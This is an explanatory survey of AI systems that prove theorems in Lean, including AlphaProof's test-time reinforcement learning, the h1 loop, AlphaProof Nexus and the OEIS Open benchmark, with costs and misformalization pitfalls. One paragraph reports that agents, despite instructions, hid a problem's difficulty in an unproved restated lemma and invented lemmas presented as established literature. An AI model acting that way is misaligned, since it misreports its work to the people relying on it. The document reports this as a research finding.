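TTRL begins by giving Google's language model Gemini the target in Lean, along with some examples from a set of 791 pairs, each a problem and a variant. The examples show familiar ways to approach a hard problem, such as simplifying it, generalising it, proposing a lemma, looking for an analogy or borrowing from an existing proof. Gemini writes either single variants or related sets, such as the parts of a possible proof. A separate program makes small, systematic changes to the target's hypotheses and conclusion.

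Lean then checks that each variant is well-formed, but not whether it is true. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the target, become starting points for more variants, for up to 15 rounds. After removing duplicates, Hubert and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.

The theorem below, known as Nesbitt's inequality, is much too easy to need TTRL, but it shows what variants can look like.

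```lean
theorem target (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    3 / 2 ≤ a / (b + c) + b / (c + a) + c / (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The variants in the table are invented, and a, b and c are positive throughout.

| Kind of variant | Statement | What the network could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification (c = b) | a/(2b) + 2b/(a + b) ≥ 3/2 | To multiply out the denominators, which leaves (a − b)² ≥ 0 |
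| Lemma | a/b + b/a ≥ 2 | A fact that gives the target when applied to each pair among b + c, c + a and a + b |
| Generalisation | a/(b + kc) + b/(c + ka) + c/(a + kb) ≥ 3/(1 + k) for all k ≥ 0 | To try the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which works for every k, including the target's k = 1 |
| Analogy | a²/(b + c) + b²/(c + a) + c²/(a + b) ≥ (a + b + c)/2 | To use Cauchy–Schwarz on a sum of fractions |
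| Changed conclusion | The target with > in place of ≥ | To test a = b = c = 1, which refutes this variant and shows where the target is an equality |

Rute relays examples from a podcast interview with Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind. AlphaProof might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit.

### Training the specialist

The specialist starts as a copy of the network from the end of main training and goes through the same loop, but on the target and its variants. Once the specialist has proved the target, the matchmaker stops assigning it and its variants.

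Some settings differ from those in main training, according to Hubert and colleagues' supplementary tables. In TTRL, a quarter of the training data comes from Mathlib and from samples produced by the main model, compared with a tenth from Mathlib in main training. This probably helps the specialist keep its general skills. TTRL also increases the search budget much faster. A variant starts with 125 simulations, and the number doubles with each recent failure, reaching 16,000 after seven. In main training, a statement starts with 250 simulations and the number grows by 17% per failure, so it would take 27 failures to reach 16,000.

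One run can train on the pooled variants of many targets, and Hubert and colleagues' benchmark results come from such runs. The specialist in those results is therefore trained for a collection of problems, and practice on one target's variants may have helped with another target.

### Why the checker has to be exact

Nobody knows which of the hundreds of thousands of variants are true, and there are too many for people to check. Lean provides all the feedback by accepting proofs or disproofs. Mistakes by the checker would be especially harmful here because the variants are so alike. An invalid trick that passed on one variant would probably pass on many others, and the network would quickly learn to use it on the target.

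*TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) uses the name "test-time reinforcement learning" for a different method, which trains a model on questions without known answers. The model answers each question many times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The trained model could do better than the majority votes it had learned from, and it came close to a model trained on the correct answers.

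As with all majority voting, the most common answer may be wrong, and in this method the model also trains on that answer. If the model learned to reproduce only the rewarded responses, as in the idealised expert iteration above, it would give the wrong answer every time after a single round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a gradual form of this failure, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote with each round. It proposes checking answers with an external tool before counting them.

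Training on variants doesn't remove the problem if the reward still comes from a vote. *TTVS* (2026) describes a method that writes variants of test questions, much as AlphaProof does, but rewards answers that agree with the majority. Hubert and colleagues also cite LADDER, which practises on simplified integrals and checks its answers numerically, giving it evidence of whether they are correct. Voting would be hard to apply to formal proofs because two correct proofs of a theorem rarely have the same text.

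### What TTRL added on the benchmarks

The table compares TTRL with AlphaProof's ordinary tree search on formal-imo and on the held-out PutnamBench problems. It also shows the extra compute per problem for each percentage point gained over the row above.

| Method and average compute per problem | formal-imo | TPU-days per added point | PutnamBench | TPU-days per added point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
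| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | | 27.9% | |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 0.05 | 39.4% | 0.04 |
| TTRL, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 5 | 45.5% | 8 |
| TTRL, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 102 | 56.1% | 42 |

On formal-imo, the first points gained through TTRL took about 100 times as much compute as those gained through search, and later points took about 2,000 times as much. Raising the TTRL budget from 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem used about 116,000 more TPU-days across all 258 problems and solved about 11 more of them, or roughly 10,000 TPU-days for each additional solution. The full TTRL budget for formal-imo was 129,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 used for AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning.

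These budgets are averages, the total compute divided by the number of problems in the benchmark. Suppose a run on 100 problems averages 50 TPU-days per problem. If the prover solves 40 of them after 5 TPU-days each, the other 60 average 80 TPU-days each. The average therefore overstates the compute used on the easier problems and understates the compute used on the unsolved ones. Hubert and colleagues describe the TTRL figures as training compute, so they may leave out the compute used to generate the variants.

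Search had already solved 97.7% of miniF2F, which left little room for improvement. TTRL solved 97.5% with 50 TPU-days and 99.6%, or all but one of the 244 problems, with 500.

The gains varied a lot by subject.

| Benchmark and subject | Search, 12 TPU-hours | TTRL, 50 TPU-days | TTRL, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| formal-imo, algebra | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| formal-imo, number theory | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
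| formal-imo, combinatorics | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| PutnamBench, algebra | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| PutnamBench, analysis | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| PutnamBench, number theory | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| PutnamBench, linear algebra | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |

AlphaProof solved only about five more combinatorics problems with a thousand times as much compute. When a problem depends on an unusual construction, practising on variants helps only if some of them lead the network towards it. The main training may also have prepared AlphaProof less well for combinatorics, because the system that translated its training problems into Lean made many more mistakes there than in algebra.

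### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested an earlier version of AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. The team stopped main training and fixed all the settings before the organisers released the problems, so AlphaProof couldn't have memorised the solutions.

Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who had agreed to judge the results, mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the problems once they were in Lean. The experts' first attempts to translate problem 5, about a snail crossing a grid with hidden monsters, failed, and they had no formal statement by the end of the first day. The task in the official IMO problem is to find how many attempts the snail needs if it remembers what it has seen and follows the best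 strategy. A formal statement has to define all of this precisely, which may be why the translation was so difficult. In a side experiment, Google DeepMind's automatic translator correctly formalized problems 1, 2 and 6.

Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, produced 500 candidate answers for each, and the correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof then tried to refute the candidates. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

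Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. Most wrong answers to a question like this have a simple counterexample. For example, "all integers" fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which isn't a multiple of 2.

Problem 6 asks for the smallest c such that, for every function f on the rational numbers that satisfies a certain condition, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The correct answer is 2. To refute the answer 3, AlphaProof would have to prove that there are never more than two values, which is a large part of the original problem. Refuting any larger answer would require a similar proof. To refute the answer 1, it would need an example with two values, such as f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x. This probably explains why so few refutations succeeded.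 If the 500 candidates were all different, about 460 wrong ones remained unrefuted.

AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of TTRL on each. It didn't solve the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion among Lean users, points out that in problems about games, simulating a game can suggest a strategy, but a proof has to cover everything the opponent might do.

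A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Gowers and Myers gave all four solutions full marks, for 28 of 42 points. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that this was one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Only five contestants solved problem 6.

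The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard joked to Wieser that the students would also have solved far more problems with three days, though he called the result a big advance. The published accounts give the length of the Olympiad runs in days but not the number of chips used, so we can't compare them with the benchmark budgets.

The proofs were odd. Floris van Doorn, another participant in the discussion, noticed that the proof of problem 2 begins by induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2, and then carries out the whole argument in the base case. Lean accepts this because every step is valid. Lean experts at Google DeepMind added comments to help people follow the published proofs.

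### Would more search have done as well?

Hubert and colleagues write that TTRL often finds proofs that a larger tree search could not. Their results don't settle this, because the reported tree searches used at most 12 TPU-hours per problem, while the TTRL runs in the table used 100 or 1,000 times as much. Without a comparison at equal compute, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning rather than the larger budget.

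Extrapolating the search results gives a rough substitute for a direct comparison with TTRL. Each doubling of search compute added about 1.2 percentage points on formal-imo and 1.4 on PutnamBench. If these gains continued, search with 500 TPU-days per problem would solve about 56% of formal-imo and 53% of PutnamBench, not far below TTRL's 58.3% and 56.1%. With 50 TPU-days, search would solve about 48% of PutnamBench, more than TTRL's 45.5%.

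Search probably would not keep improving at this rate, though. Most of its gain on formal-imo came from number theory, where the same extrapolation gives an implausible 88%. In other subjects, search had nearly stopped helping. On PutnamBench's analysis problems, a 360-fold increase in search raised the solve rate from 40.1% to 43.0%. Extending that trend to 500 TPU-days gives about 46%, compared with 64.3% for TTRL. In linear algebra, more search raised the solve rate only from 16.5% to 16.7%, while TTRL reached 38.9%, although there are only 18 such problems. Learning probably adds something beyond extra compute, mainly where search has stalled, but only a much longer search on the same problems could confirm this.

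Another possibility is that AlphaProof simply benefited from more training. The benchmark runs pooled the variants of many problems and used more compute than main training. Google DeepMind could test this by using the same amount of compute to train on ordinary problems and comparing the results. However, Hubert and colleagues report that TTRL's success depends on the quality and number of variants, which is some evidence that the choice of practice problems matters.

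According to Rute, Kohli also said in the podcast that earlier approaches couldn't have solved the Olympiad problems even with months of computing. Rute took this as a sign that learning from variants was AlphaProof's main advance, but he had hoped the eventual paper would test the method's contribution separately.

### Later uses

Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, also trains during the attempt. It first tries the main problem and many lemmas that a language model has suggested for proving it (*Aristotle*, 2025). If this fails to solve the main problem, Aristotle retrains on records of these searches and tries again. It therefore practises on possible parts of a proof, and a lemma from one proposed proof can help with a lemma from another. Its developers observed that retraining made attempts more efficient and more specialised, both before and during the 2025 Olympiad, though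 this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

They found the training particularly useful when Lean lacked convenient tools for a subject and the prover had to build higher-level constructions from long chains of basic commands. Once the network had learned such a chain, it could reuse it in later attempts.

*OEIS Open* (2026) describes a larger system in which language-model agents call AlphaProof to search for proofs of individual subgoals. (The next section covers such systems.) It is still unclear whether TTRL can help much with research mathematics. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, while research often requires new ones.

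## General models working in a loop with Lean

Many of the best results in formal proof in 2026 came from general language models that edit a Lean file, read Lean's response, and try again until Lean accepts a proof or the budget runs out. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) describes such a loop, built at Meta. Using OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5, it proved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems with one run per problem. Pythagoras-Prover, a specialised model, had proved 93 with 2,048 attempts per problem.

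### How the loop works

h1 starts from a file that contains the formal statement and `sorry`. The model changes the file by replacing one passage at a time. After every edit, Lean compiles the file and returns its errors and the goals that are still open. Between edits, the model can search Mathlib for a lemma, look up a definition, or test a few lines in a separate Lean session. When it thinks the proof is complete, it submits the file. A separate program, SafeVerify, compares the submission with an untouched copy of the statement, rejects any added axioms, and runs the new declarations through Lean's kernel again.

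If SafeVerify rejects the file, or the model runs out of turns for that round, a second call to a language model writes a summary listing the lemmas that Lean has accepted, the approaches that failed and the useful names found in searches. The next round starts with the current file and this summary but without the rest of the conversation. One successful attempt took 1,123 rounds, and another took 95 hours.

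A bad summary can mislead every later round, because the model has no other memory of its earlier work. If the summary reports as a fact that the theorem is false, the model may never question it. h1's instructions therefore require the summary to present mathematical beliefs as the model's beliefs, and to state as fact only what is in the file or in Lean's messages. The summary also must not pass on the opinion that a problem is too hard. The model's own instructions include the story of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework.

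### What an error message adds

A bare rejection provides little information when success is unlikely. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, learning that an attempt failed provides about 0.0014 bits. Lean's messages provide more because they also show where the proof failed and what remains to be proved.

Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so n + 0 = n is true by definition, but 0 + n = n needs a proof. A model might try induction and leave one case open to see what that case requires.

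```lean
theorem zero_add_test (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => sorry
```

Lean accepts the first case and reports the goal in the second:

```lean
k : Nat, ih : 0 + k = k ⊢ 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1
```

Lean's feedback now shows that only one gap remains and that the assumption `ih` almost fills it. Regrouping the left side as (0 + k) + 1 makes `ih` apply, so `rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]` finishes the proof. If Lean had only rejected the proof, the model couldn't have distinguished this small gap from a plan that couldn't work.

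As in tree search, though, Lean can't check whether the overall plan will work, so a model working on an open problem can prove many lemmas that don't help solve it.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind reported the first large test on open problems in May 2026. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a framework for building agents from Lean and Google's general model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its basic agent is a loop much like h1's, with no dedicated search tools. Several copies can run in parallel without sharing anything.

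The full agent adds an evolutionary search. Ten copies of the model share a collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but still contain `sorry`. The copies can also send individual subgoals to AlphaProof, which runs a small tree search on each, typically with 400 simulations.

An evolutionary method needs a way to compare candidates, but Lean gives the same result for every unfinished sketch. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks the sketches seven at a time, and the system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, as in chess. It picks the next sketch to work on from the 64 highest-rated, with a bonus for those it has rarely picked. AlphaProof's tree search gives a similar bonus to rarely tried tactics.

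Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that volunteers had stated in Formal Conjectures by early February 2026, and it proved 9. They also had Gemini choose and formalize 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), and the agent proved 44 of them.

One Erdős problem, open since 1970, is to find an infinite set of whole numbers in which no element divides the sum of two larger elements. The set must also be fairly dense, with at least C√N elements up to N for some constant C > 0 and every large N. The agent built the set from widely separated blocks. Each block has its own odd prime p, which divides every element of that block, and every element of a later block leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. If a is in the block, and at least one of two larger elements b and c is in a later block, then b +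 c leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by p, so a can't divide it.

All the numbers in a block lie between some P and 1.1P, so b + c is between 1.8 and 2.2 times a, and a can divide it only if b + c = 2a. The agent's proof excludes this case by choosing blocks that contain no three equally spaced numbers, a well-known type of construction. This step was unnecessary, because b and c are both larger than a and their sum is always more than 2a. After the team shared the solution, someone noticed that a small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered the question.

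Inference cost a few hundred dollars for each solved Erdős problem. As Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge, this figure leaves out most of the cost of discovery, because nobody knew in advance which nine problems the agent could solve. They don't give the total. If each of the 353 problems had cost just $300, the total would have been about $11,800 per solved problem.

They later tested simpler agents on the nine problems, and the basic agent also solved all of them. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two problems, but cost about twice as much as the basic agent on most of the others. Because the full agent had already solved all nine, the comparison couldn't reveal any problems that only the basic agent would solve.

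### The same conjectures three months later

*OEIS Open*, by Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI, turned the 492 conjectures into a public benchmark. Its agent runs a model in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that shows the remaining budget. The model can use Lean, Python and the algebra program SageMath, and may prove either the conjecture or its negation. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, or 30%. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%.

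The model changed along with the agent, so the jump from 44 to 147 doesn't show that the simpler agent is better. The counts also used different standards. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted a proof only if a manual review found that the conjecture was correctly formalized and previously unproved, while Adamczewski took the formal statements as they were. When he ran a second checker over Opus 4.8's submissions, the count fell to 144, mainly because five of the formal statements had an unusual defect.

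The benchmark does provide a fairer test of whether more elaborate agents help. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, Adamczewski ran the same models in a more complex agent that could delegate work to subagents and keep a lasting memory, but this did not raise the score. Letting the models search 476,000 mathematics papers in another test did not raise it either.

A solved conjecture cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model, and the AlphaProof Nexus team estimated about $10 for theirs. Failures account for most of the spending here too. Opus 4.8 left 345 conjectures unsettled, and unsuccessful attempts typically ran until they hit the $50 spending limit. If all 345 did, the cost per solved conjecture, including failures, was about $127.

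### How h1 compares with engineered systems

PutnamBench no longer distinguishes the best systems by how many problems they solve. Aleph Prover and Humanfia had solved all 672 by late August 2026. h1 did the same after eight more attempts at each of its last two problems, including one whose formal statement the benchmark's maintainers had since corrected. h1 cost about $18 per problem, including failed attempts, while Aleph Prover reported $74 and Humanfia $44.50. The benchmark is still useful for comparing costs, but the models may have seen published solutions to the older Putnam problems in training.

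Newer problems reduce that worry. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, h1 proved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad once they were stated in Lean, for about $8 each. The six runs took less than five hours in total. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of the three problems it solved in 2024.

Moalla and colleagues argue that many teams have built complicated workflows around language models without first testing a good simple loop. They compared h1 with several such workflows, using the same model where they could.

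| Task and model | Engineered system | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 597 of 672 at $1.47 per problem | 598 at $1.08 |
| 2025 Putnam competition, Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 12 of 12 | 11 |
| FormalQualBench, Claude Opus 4.6, four hours | OpenGauss: 8 of 23 | 8 in the best of four runs |
| FormalQualBench, Claude Opus 4.7, no time limit | MerLean: 10 of 23 at $118 per success | 9 at $44 |
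| Six Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full AlphaProof Nexus: 72% of attempts | 69% |

Goedel-Architect plans a proof as a network of lemmas and assigns agents to prove them. MerLean recursively breaks theorems into parts, and OpenGauss uses written instructions for cycles of planning, proving and review. FormalQualBench contains 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams.

The results support the claim that the simple loop proves roughly as much as the engineered systems, usually at lower cost, but not that it proves more. The engineered system is slightly ahead in three of the five rows, and h1's other three runs with Opus 4.6 solved only 7, 6 and 6 problems. The first row is also an inexact comparison, because the detailed results list Goedel-Architect's run as using both DeepSeek V4 Flash and the larger V4 Pro.

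Decomposition can still help. With Opus 4.7, MerLean proved a theorem in group theory in just over three hours by splitting it into 32 parts. Eleven h1 attempts with the same model failed, taking a total of 255 hours and costing $6,000. When Moalla and colleagues switched to GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved the theorem without any prescribed decomposition.

### The model, the search and the interface

A prover's score depends on the model that generates the steps, how the system organises its search, and the model's interface to Lean. Each row below changes one of these and keeps the others as similar as the experiments allow. FATE-X is a set of 100 algebra problems at or above doctoral exam level, and Putnam100 is a 100-problem subset of PutnamBench.

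| Part changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 3.1 Pro against GPT-5.6 Sol, both in h1 | FATE-X: 81 at $113 per problem against 90 at $38 |
| Model | Gemini 3.0 Flash against Gemini 3.1 Pro, both in DeepMind's basic loop | 0 against 9 of the nine Erdős problems |
| Search | Basic loop against evolution with AlphaProof, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro | All nine Erdős problems for both; cost depends on the problem |
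| Search | Plain loop against subagents and memory, same models | OEIS subset: no gain |
| Interface | h1 without and with search, testing and inspection tools, Gemini 3 Flash | Putnam100: 49 against 69 |
| Interface | The same comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro | FATE-X: 49 against 63 |
| Summaries between rounds | h1 without and with them, DeepSeek V4 Flash | PutnamBench: 554 against 598 |

The choice of model makes the largest difference on open problems. In DeepMind's basic loop, Gemini 3.0 Flash made 100 attempts at each of the nine Erdős problems and solved none. AlphaProof on its own, using about 64 TPU-hours per problem, also solved none. Changing how the search was organised had smaller and less consistent effects.

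The interface between the model and Lean can greatly affect results. AxProverBase, another simple loop, makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and $20 per problem, it solved 18 of the Putnam100 problems, while h1 solved 69. In AxProverBase, 42% of this model's failed compilations were caused by importing a library file that doesn't exist. h1 prevents that mistake by importing all of Mathlib at the start. On one 1972 Putnam problem, AxProverBase compiled 287 times and spent its $20 without finding a proof, while h1 solved the problem for 15 cents.

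This also means that the three contributions can't simply be added up. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely makes the import mistake, and it beats Gemini 3 Flash in AxProverBase. In h1, where neither model can make that mistake, Gemini 3 Flash leads by 69 problems to 61. A ranking of models can therefore depend on the interface.

Removing any one tool from h1 reduced the number of problems solved by at most four, and any one search tool on its own provided most of the benefit of the full set. The model apparently needs some way to look things up and test them, but the choice of tool doesn't matter much.

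The number of turns between summaries also affects the results. h1 solved 50 of the Putnam100 problems with a summary after every turn, 72 with a summary every ten turns, and 60 with one every 200. Frequent restarts from a summary lose useful context. They also cost more, because providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed. Very long conversations seem to make the model less effective.

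The program also has to keep the model from stopping early. Opus 4.8 solved 63 of the FATE-X problems in the coding agent Claude Code, and 73 with h1's prompt and Lean tools added. It solved 83 in h1 itself, which always starts another round after a rejection. On one problem, Claude Code submitted the same file 170 times without changing it, while h1 edited its file after each of 17 setbacks and then solved the problem.

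### One long attempt or several short ones

In a loop that can run for days, pass@1 depends on how long the attempt is allowed to run. A user with a fixed budget can spend it all on one long attempt or divide it among several short ones.

Whether one long attempt is better than several short ones depends on whether an attempt becomes more or less likely to succeed as it goes on. Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of finding a proof with its first $50. If it fails but has built up useful lemmas, its chance with the next $50 might be 50%. One $100 attempt then succeeds 60% of the time, while at least one of two separate $50 attempts succeeds 36% of the time. If the model has instead settled on a bad approach, its chance with the next $50 might be 10%. The long attempt then succeeds 28% of the time, which is worse than the 36% for two short ones. If the chance stays at 20%, the two strategies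 are equally good.

Moalla and colleagues compared continuing a single attempt with repeating attempts on Erdős problems from the AlphaProof Nexus test, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16 attempts per problem. On five of the problems, a single attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Groups of three attempts, stopped as soon as one succeeded, cost an average of $202 to reach at least that rate. Continuing was therefore about a third cheaper at this success rate.

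With a larger budget, repeated attempts do better than a single one. The success rates imply that three full-length attempts solve these five problems about 96% of the time on average, and six attempts more than 99%. The success rate of a single attempt never exceeded 82.5% before the runs ended. The best way to divide the budget among attempts also varied by problem, so it would be hard to choose in advance.

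The sixth problem, number 125, concerns sums x + y, where x has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and y has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. AlphaProof Nexus proved that these sums have lower density zero, meaning roughly that they become as rare as one likes in some arbitrarily long initial stretches of the whole numbers. Its full agent succeeded in half of its attempts. All 16 h1 attempts failed because Lean timed out, which Moalla and colleagues attribute to h1's interface. With this problem included, a single h1 attempt succeeds 68.75% of the time. The five-problem comparison leaves out the problem on which the full agent has its clearest advantage.

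How researchers count failures can change the measured cost. The AlphaProof Nexus team reported the average cost of successful searches only. By that measure, h1 cost $121 and succeeded 82.5% of the time, while three attempts by DeepMind's basic agent cost $191 and succeeded 75.4% of the time. Moalla and colleagues give an invented example in which an attempt finds a proof for $1 with probability 0.8, finds one for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after spending $100. Successful attempts cost $12 on average, but the average over all attempts is $20.80. Running two attempts at once and stopping at the first proof lowers that overall average to $9.92 and raises the success rate from 90% to 99%. In this example, an attempt that doesn't succeed quickly probably won't succeed cheaply, so a second attempt is worth more than continuing the first.

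### Can enough search replace insight?

Success rates on open problems are low, which is a reason to doubt the view, encouraged by the results above, that a machine can solve hard mathematical problems without insight by trying enough proofs. AlphaProof Nexus proved 2.5% of the Erdős problems it tried. h1, with GPT-5.6 Sol, settled 8 of 236 targets that Formal Conjectures listed as open, or 3.4%. Two of the eight were graph-theory conjectures whose formal statements the team first had to correct.

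h1 with the same model proved 78 of 100 research conjectures that people had already solved, all from the same collection. Solved problems tend to be easier, and the model may have known the published arguments. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but both suggest the loop is much better at completing a proof when the main idea is familiar or easy to find.

Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best unfinished sketches from a sample of failed attempts on Erdős problems. The agent often put the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left `sorry` as its proof. It did this despite instructions not to. In other sketches, it invented lemmas and left them unproved, presenting them as established results from the literature.

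In *OEIS Open*, each tenfold increase in spending added only about ten percentage points to the share of conjectures settled. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, settled 44% of the 100-conjecture subset with $200 per conjecture. If the trend continued in a straight line, settling all of them would take about $80 million per conjecture. That figure is not a literal forecast, but at this rate better models are a far more practical route than larger budgets. These conjectures have also probably received little attention, since the encyclopedia lists no links or references in the sequence entries for 47% of them.

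Some evidence supports the opposing view. The nine Erdős proofs include real constructions, and published attempts at several of the problems had failed. One of h1's results is that W(k)/2^k grows without limit, where the van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N with two colours contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. A success rate also depends on the list of problems, and a list that includes famous conjectures will produce a low rate however good the prover is.

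Whether such proofs involve insight depends partly on how insight is defined. The amount of search alone doesn't explain them, since a weaker model with the same loop and 100 attempts per problem found none of the nine. Search gives a model more chances to find a proof using ideas it can already generate. That is enough for some neglected problems, because the solution combines standard methods in a way that no one had worked through.

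### Larger proofs and outside checks

AlphaProof Nexus has also produced results outside these lists. In optimization, it proved a faster convergence rate for a known algorithm and found the step schedule that achieves it. Two researchers outside the project, Yang Cai and Weiqiang Zheng, have since extended that result. In algebraic geometry, it settled the remaining case of a question that had been open for about 15 years. The question concerns Hilbert functions, which count the independent polynomials of each degree in an algebraic structure.

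The evidence for each result consists of a mechanical check of the proof and a human judgment that the formal statement is the right one. For the nine Erdős problems, Lean accepted the proofs, experts on the DeepMind team confirmed the statements, and anyone can download the files and rerun the check. The results are also included in a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems kept by the mathematician Terence Tao and others. The OEIS record is less complete, since the paper reports 44 proofs but Adamczewski found 38 in the public repository. SafeVerify accepted the proofs of h1's eight results, and the team has asked the maintainers of Formal Conjectures to mark the problems as solved.

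Other systems formalize arguments that already exist in prose. Mathematicians have used Aristotle to formalize AI-written proofs of several Erdős problems. The company Math Inc. used its agent Gauss on Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. Anthropic has published a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. In such cases the main ideas are already known, and the remaining work is to fill in every step. Unlike these systems, which rely on general models, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 uses its own model trained to use Lean's tools.

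Because h1 works on a single file, it can't handle a proof as large as that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Larger projects have to divide the work among many files and agents. Moalla and colleagues cite OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours in that effort, though its scale is not evidence that the proof is correct.

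Some discoveries can be checked without Lean. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. The conjecture is that a map given by polynomials can be undone by another polynomial map if a determinant computed from its derivatives is a nonzero constant. Anyone with an algebra program can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place.

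In May, OpenAI also announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry, and in August it announced ten more results. *OEIS Open* notes that such announcements omit how many problems the AI tried, what the failures cost and how much mathematicians guided the work. A correct proof still settles the mathematical question, but readers can't calculate the AI's success rate without knowing how many problems it tried.

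## What an accepted proof does not establish

When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that the proof term proves a particular formal statement from a set of axioms, provided that the kernel works as intended. Kernel bugs are rare, but the axioms may include an unjustified one, and the formal statement may differ from the theorem the mathematician had in mind. This last problem, called misformalization, is common even in collections that experts maintain.

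### How formal statements go wrong

Mathematicians leave out conditions that any reader would assume, but a Lean statement includes only the conditions written in it. Moalla and colleagues ran into this with the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous open problem. It says roughly that a smooth four-dimensional space with the same general shape as a sphere (homotopy equivalent to it) is a sphere. The version in Formal Conjectures left out the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two different points to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. A line with two copies of the point 0 breaks this condition, because every neighbourhood of one copy overlaps every neighbourhood of the other. Most mathematicians exclude such spaces by definition. Without the condition the formal statement was false, and h1 found a short disproof that has no bearing on the real conjecture. Another contributor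 had meanwhile added the condition and a Lean counterexample to the old version.

Hypotheses can also contradict each other, and then every conclusion follows. Suppose an exercise is to prove that if x is a complex number and x² + 1 = 0, then x⁴ = 1, but a translator declares x to be real. The theorem below has the same mistake and an absurd conclusion.

```lean
theorem fourth_power (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 + 1 = 0) : x ^ 4 = 7 := by
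  linarith [sq_nonneg x]
```

No real number satisfies `h`, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean accepts a proof of it. Hubert and colleagues found and corrected statements in miniF2F that had contradictory hypotheses or were false.

Definitions in Lean sometimes behave unexpectedly in special cases. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of "3/2 = 1.5". If the translator doesn't specify the type of number, Lean treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers and rounds the quotient down, so the provable statement is 3/2 = 1. Similarly, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers. Moalla and colleagues found a geometric case in Erdős Problem 507, which concerns the smallest triangle formed by a set of points. The formal version used signed area, which is negative when the corners run clockwise, and also allowed two corners to be the same point.

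The order of "for every" and "there exists" can also change a statement's meaning. A formal version of one of Ben Green's open problems required a single number to be the answer for every N, although the true answer depends on N. Yanahama and Sannai also cite a study by Wu and colleagues of 150 failed translations, in which mismatched definitions were the most common failure.

### Questions that serve as their own answers

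Problems that begin "find all" have a further difficulty, because the solver has to supply part of the statement. For example, if the problem is to find all real x with x² = x + 2, the solver fills in the answer as well as the proof.

```lean
def answer : Set ℝ := {x | x ^ 2 = x + 2}

theorem solutions : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = x + 2} = answer := rfl
```

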